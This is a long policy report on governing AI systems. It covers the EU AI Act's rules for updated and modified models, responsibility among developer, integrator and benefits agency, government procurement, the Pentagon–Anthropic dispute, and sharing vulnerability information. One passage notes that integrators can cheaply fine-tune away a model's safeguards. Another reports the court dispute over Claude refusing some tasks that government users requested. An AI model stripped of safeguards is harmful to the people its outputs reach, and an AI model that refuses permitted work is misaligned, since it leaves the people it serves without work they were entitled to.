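Under the last row, an agency that starts using a claims agent in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly before then. Claimants would get most of the Act's protection almost three years later than if the agency had waited a month. The later deadline gives agencies a reason to buy early and to describe later changes as minor.

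### When an update counts as a new system

Under the Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. The rule was not written for monthly model updates, and Schnurr (2026) examines several cases where it is awkward to apply in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. The paper was written for a think tank that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

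In one case, a vendor replaces the model in its recruitment tool with a newer version, which greatly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether the tool needs a new assessment depends on which future changes the vendor described in the first one. This gives integrators like this vendor a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. A regulator could counter this by allowing a planned update without a new assessment only if the first assessment names the tests that each new version must pass.

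In another case, a hospital uses four AI systems. The first scores patients' risk before surgery, and the others use that score to advise on anaesthetics, raise alarms on the ward and allocate beds. The first system's vendor then improves the scoring for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the ward alarms may now work worse because their designers tested them with the old scores.

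AI agents may also end up doing high-risk work that no one decided to give them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked agents as high-risk where their actions serve a high-risk purpose. This is sensible because an integrator could otherwise split the claims agent into five smaller agents and argue that none of them makes a decision.

### The compute threshold for modified models

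Under a separate rule in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations, an integrator would have to use more than 10²⁵. If the integrator doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the Act's most capable class and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

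Very few integrators will reach this threshold. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. In the same research, most of the improvements studied, including fine-tuning and better tools, raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. An integrator can therefore cheaply make a model much more capable, or remove its safeguards, without becoming a new provider.

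A modifier that crosses the line has duties only for its own changes, as MLex's *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* explains. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't settle who must update the model's documentation when a modification falls below the line. The next firm to use the model could then be relying on an outdated description.

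The claims agent's integrator would still have the duties for high-risk systems, because the threshold does not affect them. But if the agent failed, two authorities might have to investigate. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The claims agent comes from a separate integrator, so a national authority would supervise it while the AI Office supervised the model.

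### Should the law cover firms that modify models?

American proposals mostly don't regulate integrators. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act all apply to companies that train very large models, so they would not cover the firm that built the claims agent. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does address organisations that build or use AI products, but it is voluntary.

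An American claimant would have to rely on older law, which binds the agency more than its supplier. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments.

Williams and colleagues give several reasons for regulating firms that modify models. A modification can undo safeguards that the law required the developer to install, and if the law covers only developers, a regulator can't act against the firm responsible. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the parent to do.

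The objections to regulating integrators that modify AI models are mostly practical. The Hugging Face platform alone hosted over 900,000 models by early 2025, many apparently modified versions of others. Small firms would find compliance expensive, and regulators would struggle to check so many models. An integrator may also lack the access it needs to find or fix a problem in the model. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, although it is hard to prove that a model caused a given harm.

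They recommend voluntary guidance first, along with a duty on developers to consider how others might modify their models. If that proves inadequate, the law could cover a firm that modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards or has other reason to think it has created an unacceptable risk. The firm would have to register and show it had dealt with the risk.

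This is a better test than compute alone because it would cover someone who strips out a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars. But it would probably not cover the claims agent, since the integrator left the safeguards in place and nobody will build a weapon with the agent. Rules for severe risks from modified models should depend on what a firm did to the model, while rules for unfair decisions about benefits should depend on what the product decides about people. The EU has both kinds of rule, although its rule for modified models is weak, and the American laws and bills above have neither.

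### Who has final authority over an action?

A developer can't learn from testing a model whether a particular claim should be closed on a particular day. Wang (2026) generalises from this point in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, arguing that developers should have strong authority over whether to release a dangerous capability. Wang would give the final say over an action to the organisation that authorises it and bears its consequences. Where the capability and the action both carry serious risks, Wang argues that both parties should have to agree.

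Wang gives ordinary examples, such as sending a file to an outside law firm, changing a live computer system or giving a contractor temporary access. In each case, the facts that matter are specific to the organization using the model. A developer can teach its model to be careful with files, but the developer doesn't know whether a particular law firm is an approved recipient.

Wang is right about this, but few people would disagree. The paper argues mainly against Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants models tested before release and has not asked to approve a benefits agency's decisions. Wang also works for a company and designed the recommended scheme, in which every action carries a record of the policy, approval and result, and acknowledges that this could bias the comparison.

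Deployers may not be able to use the authority they have. A caseworker who must approve 200 proposals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. According to Wang, IBM found that two thirds of the technology chiefs it surveyed were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used an older, rule-based software system to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong. In cases where staff had played some part, about 44 percent were wrong. That is still a terrible error rate, but human involvement seems to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

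Wang's principle also leaves out the claimant. If authority should belong to whoever bears the consequences, the agency is an odd choice, because it will face an appeal while the claimant may lose a home. The agency still has to decide, since claimants can't approve their own claims. But its authority is legitimate only if claimants know that an AI agent was involved, can reach a person and can get mistakes reversed quickly.

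### What cloud computing can teach

Cloud companies have for years divided security with their customers under a "shared-responsibility model". Amazon Web Services describes its own part as security "of" the cloud and the customer's as security "in" the cloud. A customer that rents a bare server must update its own operating system and control who can log in, while Amazon protects the building and the hardware. A customer that buys a finished email service leaves almost everything but its accounts and data to the supplier.

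This approach suits some parts of AI well. The developer can secure its weights and data centres, the integrator can secure its connections, and the agency can control its staff's accounts. Publishing a list of these responsibilities for every AI product would prevent a lot of confusion.

Even in cloud computing, responsibility is hard to divide cleanly. In 2019 an attacker used a badly configured firewall at the bank Capital One to take data on about 100 million Americans from Amazon's servers. Capital One was responsible for the configuration, and a US regulator fined it $80 million. But the attacker had also used a feature of Amazon's service that gave out login credentials too easily, and Amazon introduced a safer version a few months later. Amazon could protect all its customers with one change, which no single customer could do.

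Dividing responsibility by component works less well for AI behaviour. A customer can check a storage service against a precise specification, but nobody can write a complete specification for how a model should read a claimant's letter. A model update can also change how parts the integrator never touched behave, and the integrator's fine-tuning can weaken the developer's safeguards. A list of who owns each component would not have helped the hospital in Schnurr's example, where every component did what its vendor intended. Someone also has to be responsible for testing the whole system after each change, and that should normally be the integrator, with the agency's help.

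### How an improved model could close the wrong claims

Suppose the claims agent handles 5,000 claims a week. The agency lets it close a claim without a caseworker's approval if the claimant has not sent the required papers within 30 days. The agent normally closes 300 claims a week this way.

About 400 of the 5,000 claimants send blurry phone photos. The old model guessed at the text and marked only 20 of these claims as unreadable. The developer then releases an improved version that more often reports when it can't read something, and it marks 240 of the 400 as unreadable. But the integrator has instructed the agent to treat an unreadable paper as a missing one, so the agent now closes 520 claims a week.

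The integrator had set the agent to always use the newest version of the model, so the change took effect overnight. Nobody at the agency noticed until the first appeals arrived three weeks later. By then the agent had wrongly closed 660 more claims than it would have under the old model.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | What it must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The new version reports unreadable images more often | Warn integrators about the change and keep the old version available | Each version's release date, known changes in behaviour and test results |
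| Integrator | Its instructions treat unreadable papers as missing | Stay on the old version until it had tested the new one; have the agent ask for a clearer photograph | The version and instructions in use each day, and its tests of every change |
| Benefits agency | Many claimants send poor photographs; closures had jumped | Require a caseworker to approve closures; watch the daily count | Who approved each closure, why, and what happened on appeal |

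The integrator bears most of the blame, because it alone controlled both the instructions and the choice of version. It could have found the problem with little effort by running the new version on 500 typical past claims, where closures would have risen from about 30 to about 52.

The agency could also have caught it on the first day. It normally sees about 60 closures per working day, and the number usually varies by chance between 45 and 75. The new version closed 104 that day. An alarm set at 80 would have limited the damage to about 44 extra closures.

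The developer did little wrong, since it could not have known that an honest answer of "I can't read this" would cause anyone to lose their benefits. More testing before release would probably not have helped, because the new model would have scored better than the old one.

The agency still has to answer to the claimants. A public body can't pass its responsibility on to vendors, as Xavier (2026) argues in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. But it can write contracts that make the vendors do their part.

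### Contract terms that would close the gaps

Because the agency has no contract with the developer, the integrator has to get matching promises. The numbers below are suggestions.

| Gap | Agency's contract with the integrator | Integrator's contract with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed without warning | The integrator gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions | The developer describes known changes in behaviour and keeps the old version available for 90 days |
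| Nobody tested the new version on claims | The integrator runs each new version on 500 past claims that the agency selects, and the agency approves the results | The developer provides the new version in time for this test |
| The agent could close claims alone | The agent may not refuse, reduce or close a claim without a caseworker's approval | The developer discloses known failure modes, including with poor images |
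| Nobody acted on the jump in closures | The integrator reports closures daily; the agency may suspend the agent without penalty; the integrator restores the last approved version within four hours | The developer investigates reported faults within two working days |
| Records may disappear before an appeal | The integrator logs the version, instructions, papers, output and approver for each action until the time for appeals has passed | The developer keeps its version records for the same period |
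| Some victims never complain | The integrator identifies every affected claim within five working days, and the agency reopens them all | The developer warns integrators within 24 hours if another customer finds the same serious fault |

The contract should provide for a regular review, which Xavier suggests holding every three or six months to cover incidents, near misses and model updates. The agency should read the developer's terms before it signs, because they may limit what a government can do with the model.

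A small integrator may struggle to get what the right-hand column lists, because frontier developers mostly sell on standard terms. The EU's rule on written agreements should help from December 2027, and the AI Office may publish free model terms. Outside the EU, several agencies could insist on the same terms, so that integrators could point to a large group of customers when they negotiate.

The most valuable term takes little of the agency's staff time. If a caseworker needs five minutes to check a closure, checking 300 closures a week would take 25 hours, less than one full-time job.

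## Government as customer and research partner

A single benefits agency can rarely get a frontier developer to change its standard terms. A national government has a better chance, because it buys for hundreds of agencies and can put conditions in its contracts without waiting for a new law. Governments also help build AI by offering companies data, scientists and laboratories.

### How purchasing sets rules

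The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells civilian agencies how to buy and use AI. Its memorandum M-25-22, which covers contracts put out to bid since October 2025, bars suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also avoid depending on one supplier, for example by securing the right to move their data elsewhere. A later memorandum requires "ideological neutrality" from language models, so purchasing rules can reflect a government's political priorities as well as its safety concerns.

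A companion memorandum, M-25-21, sets rules for "high-impact" uses of AI. If the benefits agency were federal, its claims agent would almost certainly count as high-impact. The agency would have to test the agent before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give claimants a way to appeal. An agency that can't see inside a model may test it by sending it questions and checking the answers. An agency that can't meet the requirements has to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer's approval is a fairly weak check, because the same officer is responsible for getting the agency to adopt more AI.

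Suppliers also need security authorisation. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, officials vetted the company for 18 months before clearing its facilities for Top Secret work. In June 2025 its Claude models also received a high-level authorisation from FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then tested each new model before anyone used it in operations.

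Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, covers public purchasing in general.

| | United States (civilian agencies) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | Limits on training with agency data; terms that make it easier to switch supplier | At least three published performance measures for most contracts above £5 million, with yearly reports |
| Security | FedRAMP authorisation for cloud services | A basic cybersecurity certificate for many contracts that involve personal data |
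| Testing | Required before any high-impact use | No general legal test; central departments publish records of how important algorithmic tools work |
| Leaving | The government can end a contract at its own convenience, but pays for work already done | An automatic right to end a contract if the supplier becomes, for example, a national security threat |

British law also protects suppliers. Before a minister can bar a supplier from public contracts, the supplier normally has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision. The Pentagon, by contrast, heard Anthropic's objections only after blacklisting it.

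An agency's legal right to leave a vendor is of little use if nothing can replace the product. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their models to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Such prices save taxpayers money at first, but they encourage agencies to build their work around a product before they know what it will cost later.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype tools for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

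Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose and attack targets by itself. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract.

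In autumn 2025 officials told Anthropic to drop its limits and accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put similar language in all its AI contracts. Relations worsened when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Dario Amodei told officials that Anthropic did not object to that use, but they now doubted that Claude would be available when they needed it.

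At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government couldn't do without it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

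The next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, and he formalized the designation on 3 March. The following morning his negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for cyber defence. According to news reports cited in Judge Rita Lin's California ruling, the NSA had begun to deploy it. One part of the Defense Department was therefore reportedly using Anthropic's most powerful model while another was removing Claude as a security risk. Officials gave Lin no evidence to explain this.

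### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | Section 3252, the older defence purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
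| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, without first giving it a hearing. They had originally claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but unrebutted evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and the order against contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

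The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rests on the broader wording of the 2018 law. The majority held that Anthropic's motives don't matter. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing some tasks that government users requested. Even if Anthropic can't alter an installed model, the Pentagon will need new versions, which will contain whatever Anthropic has trained into them. The majority also thought that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

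Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that a law that puts "manipulate" beside "sabotage" is about deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that Congress had other threats in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, because every leading model refuses some requests, so the majority's reading could make almost any developer a supply chain risk.

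The 2018 designation still stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree to rehear it. Civilian agencies can buy Claude again but are not required to.

The Pentagon has been moving to other suppliers. In early March it gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. On 10 September, slightly past that deadline, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

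### Who should decide how a state uses a model?

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do much about a company's usage policy. A commander also needs to know in advance what a tool will do. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. That would be unworkable during a missile attack. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, soldiers would have to remember which model they could use for which task. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) to a vital supplier reserving control over lawful military uses.

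Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows how its own product fails. It had concluded from training and testing that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets alone, and a manufacturer that believes this about its product should say so. On surveillance, the company argued that "lawful" is too weak a limit. Existing law was written on the assumption that officials have too few people to read everything they collect, and AI removes that constraint. In many secret programmes, the executive branch also decides, at least at first, whether its own actions are lawful. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which makes it unlikely that the company intended sabotage.

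These positions are closer than the public quarrel suggests. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Lin accepted that it may choose its suppliers. If the two sides can't agree on terms, the Pentagon should buy from someone else. It can also reasonably keep Claude out of contractors' work on its own systems, because those systems might fail if Claude refused a task. But the Pentagon had no good reason to stop an army boot supplier from using Claude to write advertisements.

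A contract is a poor way to protect Americans from surveillance. Anthropic's limits stopped applying to the Pentagon when it changed suppliers. If Congress thinks the government should not use AI for mass surveillance, or should use autonomous weapons only under certain conditions, it can pass a law that applies no matter which model the Pentagon buys.

### What Presidential Memorandum 11 asks of suppliers

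Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. These agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they depend on, or change it significantly without government approval.

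The rule covers what a supplier could do, whatever it intends. A model installed on the government's own computers can comply fairly easily, because the developer has no access to it. Compliance is harder for a service that runs in the developer's data centre, because the developer could switch it off. The rule can also reduce safety by delaying repairs. A developer that finds a way for attackers to hijack its model would need approval before repairing the government's copy, so contracts should name someone who can give that approval within hours.

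As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement extends to subcontractors, so an integrator could lose a contract because of the model its product uses. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct, so suppliers don't know how much they can disagree with the government without risking their contracts.

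Other provisions are easier to defend. Agencies had 120 days to update their procedures so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. Intelligence and defence officials must also write standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The criticism is partly fair, because the memorandum gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce those promises.

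Three days earlier, Trump had signed executive order 14409, which lets officials test some models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The memorandum calls for national security staff to have the most advanced models "without delay". The law firm Ward & Berry argues in *Harden It or Ship It?* that the two documents give companies and agencies competing instructions.

### Building AI together

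The Genesis Mission is the largest joint attempt by the American government and companies to build AI for science. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department chooses the scientific problems, pays for much of the research and is building a shared platform of computers, data and models. Its 17 national laboratories bring decades of experimental data, scientists who understand it, and equipment such as particle accelerators. Companies bring chips, models and engineers. Twenty-four organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, had signed agreements by December 2025.

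Scientists at a government laboratory and a company's engineers might train a model on the laboratory's records of past experiments on battery materials. The model proposes new materials, a partly automated laboratory makes and tests the most promising ones, and the results go back into the model. Neither side could easily do this alone, because the company lacks the laboratory and the government lacks the best models.

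The partners also share hardware. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the government agreed to host new machines while AMD and its partners supplied equipment and capital, and both sides use the computing power. This gets scientists a computer sooner than a normal budget would, but it makes the Energy Department both host and customer of a company whose products it may later have to judge. Memorandum 11 also gives the mission a military role by directing the energy secretary to use it for national security work.

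Google DeepMind makes agreements with national governments. Under a memorandum of understanding signed in December 2025, British scientists get priority access to several of the company's research tools, and the company planned an automated materials laboratory in Britain. It also agreed to do more safety research with UK AISI. A similar partnership with India followed in February 2026. The company gains skilled users, difficult problems to work on and goodwill, while the country gets tools it could not build quickly. But such memoranda are not normally binding, so a laboratory that reorganises its work around one of these tools needs a plan in case it loses access.

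Public computing gives researchers more independence. The National AI Research Resource, which the US National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024, offers academics computing time that agencies and companies contribute. Britain has built Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Researchers can use such machines to study open-weight models or repeat a company's published experiments without asking its permission.

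Public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI are too slow to compete with those of frontier developers. If Isambard-AI did nothing else and ran at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, a typical rate, it would need about 18 months to train a model using 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's heaviest duties on AI developers can begin to apply. Frontier developers train such models in a few months.

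### Who owns the results

The order that launched the Genesis Mission told the Energy Department to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, including for discoveries from experiments that AI directs. Older rules supply most of the defaults:

- Universities and small firms can usually keep inventions they make with federal grants, while the government gets a free licence to use them.
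- In a joint research agreement with a national laboratory, each side normally owns what its own staff invent, and the company can negotiate a licence to the laboratory's share. They can keep some of the data confidential for up to five years.
- A company that pays the full cost of using a laboratory's equipment can usually keep its results private. Researchers who use it free are expected to publish.

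Lawmakers wrote these rules for patents, and the rules fit trained models badly. Suppose a company tunes its model on a laboratory's battery data. The tuned weights contain something of value from both, but they are probably not a patentable invention. The contract therefore needs to settle whether the company may use the weights in its commercial products and whether the laboratory can keep them if it changes partners. Without such terms, the public could pay to produce the data and then pay again to use a model trained on it.

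### From grants to a multinational project

Governments can take a larger role in AI development than they have in these partnerships. The main options differ in who owns the work and who directs it.

| Model | Who owns and directs it | Best argument for | Best argument against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | The recipient | Pays for many different ideas at low cost | The public has little say over what recipients do with the results |
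| Public shareholding | A private company, with government as part-owner | Taxpayers share in the profits | Strict regulation would lower the value of the government's own shares |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | Government owns the site and equipment; a contractor employs the staff | Keeps secrets under public control but can hire more flexibly than the civil service | Government may come to depend on the contractor's knowledge |
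| National project | One government | Ends the commercial race within that country and puts the weights in one secure place | Gives one government enormous power and may frighten its rivals into racing harder |
| Multinational project | Several governments | Reduces the reasons for countries to race one another | Slow to agree on, and members may keep their best work at home |

The United States has the most experience with contractor-operated laboratories, which include all but one of the Energy Department's 17. The University of California ran Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, for about sixty years. After a series of security and management failures, the department put the contract out to competition, and a new consortium that included the university took over in 2006. The buildings, most of the staff and the weapons work stayed in place. A government can't replace a frontier developer's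 management in this way. Contractor operation looks well suited to AI work that involves weapons secrets, although a laboratory could not offer researchers shares in a fast-growing company.

In 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a national AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such a project would have fewer commercial reasons to rush and could share classified warnings freely. But if the government owned the leading model, no supplier could refuse to let officials use it for mass surveillance, which was an issue in the Anthropic dispute. Supporters of the Pentagon might consider that an advantage, while anyone worried about a future president should find it alarming.

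Supporters of a multinational project often point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where 25 member states share the costs and publish the results. But particle physics is unusually easy to share because it has little immediate commercial or military value. The members of ITER, an international fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start it up about ten years later. They now expect research to begin in 2034, and an AI project that took that long would be irrelevant before it opened.

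### When the customer is also the police

A government that relies on a company's products has a reason to treat the company gently. If officials discovered a serious flaw in the model behind a military planning system, suspending the model would also halt the planning that depends on it. Grants and joint laboratories give officials another reason to be lenient, because a scandal at the company would embarrass those who chose it. The government's roles can also conflict in the opposite way, when it uses its other powers to win a dispute it has as a customer.

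The dispute with Anthropic, for example, began over how the military could use Claude, but within days of Trump's order the Treasury, the health department and the housing finance regulator were cutting off access. None of them had a dispute with the company over weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also refused a request to authorise Claude. A developer that saw this might hesitate to criticise the government or turn down a request to delay a model.

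Governments have dealt with similar conflicts by splitting agencies. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress divided it in the 1970s. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department broke up an agency that collected money from offshore drilling and also policed it.

Several agencies now combine roles in AI. The NSA helps decide which models need review and reportedly uses one of them. The Commerce Department promotes American AI exports, houses the testing centre and has used export controls to take two models off the market. UK AISI belongs to the department that negotiates partnerships with the companies UK AISI tests.

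Splitting these agencies would help with ordinary conflicts, such as a tester who hesitates to upset a colleague's research partner. It would have done little to protect Anthropic, because the order came from the president, to whom all the American agencies answer. Only rules that also bind the president can protect against such an order. Congress could require each agency to give its own reasons for dropping a supplier and to hear the supplier first, as British ministers normally must. It could also forbid officials from using safety tests or release decisions as leverage in contract negotiations. Testing bodies could publish their government's contracts with a company alongside their findings about its models, so readers can judge how much the government had to lose from a bad result.

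## How information and early access are shared

A developer that finds something dangerous has to decide whom to tell. The government is the obvious choice, but it may also be a customer and may be able to delay the developer's next model. Developers therefore have reasons to say as little as possible, and officials have their own secrets to protect.

### Who tells whom

| What people share | Who sends it and who receives it | What stays protected | What becomes public |
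|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | Developers to state offices in California and New York, and to the AI Office and national authorities in the EU | Trade secrets and security details; California exempts the reports from public-records requests | Anonymised yearly summaries in California from 2027 |
| Test results and discoveries about unreleased models | Developers to government testers and the NSA | Almost everything | Whatever the company or the tester chooses to publish |
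| Threat intelligence (who is attacking, how and against whom) | Security agencies to developers and infrastructure operators, and sometimes the reverse | Sources and methods; only cleared staff see classified versions | Unclassified advisories |
| Reports of software flaws | Researchers and AI companies to whoever maintains the software | Technical details, until a repair exists | Normally the repair and an entry in a public catalogue |

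The law sets deadlines for incident reports in the places listed, but most other sharing is voluntary. Threat intelligence is hard to share usefully. If the NSA learns that a foreign group wants to steal a developer's model weights, the most helpful warning would include the group's methods and the servers it uses. Those details might reveal how the NSA found out, so the developer may get a warning too vague to act on.

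The customs for disclosing software flaws are older and clearer than those for AI. A researcher tells the maintainer privately, often allows 90 days for a repair, and then publishes the details. They can't stay secret for long once the repair is released, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what changed.

Companies also worry that what they share will end up in a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected American companies that shared technical signs of an attack, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in late 2025 and then revived it only temporarily.

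None of these channels reaches the benefits agency directly, so it usually learns of a flaw in its claims agent when the public does or when the integrator passes on a warning.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but finding them helps little unless someone repairs them. Section 2(d) of executive order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate scanning so that organisations don't search the same code. It is also supposed to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to repair first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

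The White House (2026) named the clearinghouse Gold Eagle and said, without giving figures, that it had already begun to receive and rank flaws. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), officials launched it on 14 July, about two weeks late, and companies take part voluntarily.

Suppose three companies' models scan a piece of free software that one volunteer maintains, and each reports 100 flaws. All three report the same 70, and each reports 30 that the others don't, so the volunteer gets 300 reports of 160 different flaws. Forty of the 160 turn out not to be flaws, which leaves 120 to repair. A clearinghouse could remove the 180 duplicate or false reports and put the ten most dangerous flaws first, but at ten repairs a week the volunteer would still need 12 weeks to finish.

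*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports a similar view of the real programme, Gold Eagle. Experts said that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first.

It is unclear who runs Gold Eagle from day to day. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not named an agency to oversee daily operations, or explained how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does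 not order companies to make them. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part because the company had promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence.

CISA is the agency that normally works with infrastructure operators, so it would be the natural choice to run the programme, but it has been losing influence. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was not on the task force, and that experts thought the group could struggle to work with operators without it.

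A central list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to an attacker, and one of the agencies involved, the NSA, breaks into foreign networks as part of its work. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal a flaw it has found or keep it secret. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues that this process favours secrecy (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). A company might reasonably fear that the NSA would use a flaw before anyone repaired it. The government could reduce this fear by publicly promising that no agency will exploit a flaw it learned about through Gold Eagle.

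### Who gets a powerful model first

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in a staged release, which gives selected organisations a model before everyone else. By July, CNN reporter Gold had written that some AI companies had held back their most advanced models so that key partners could fix flaws first.

The case for early access is that attackers and defenders can use the same model to find the same flaws, but defenders need longer to act. Suppose a software maker needs 45 days to find a flaw, repair it and get the repair to its customers, while attackers need 10 days to find and exploit it. Customers are exposed for 35 days if both sides get the model on the same day, but for 5 days if the software maker gets it 30 days earlier.

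But each added partner also raises the risk of a leak. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of letting an outsider use its access, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 percent with 40 partners and 87 percent with 200. Partners also get to use the best available model before their competitors do, which could be worth a lot to a bank or a software company. For both reasons, somebody has to choose the partners carefully.

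Section 3(b)(iii) of the executive order lets the government help choose these trusted partners, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no public criteria exist, so nobody can properly assess whether an organisation is eligible. For example, a hospital group that officials passed over couldn't tell whether it was too small, too insecure or unknown to them.

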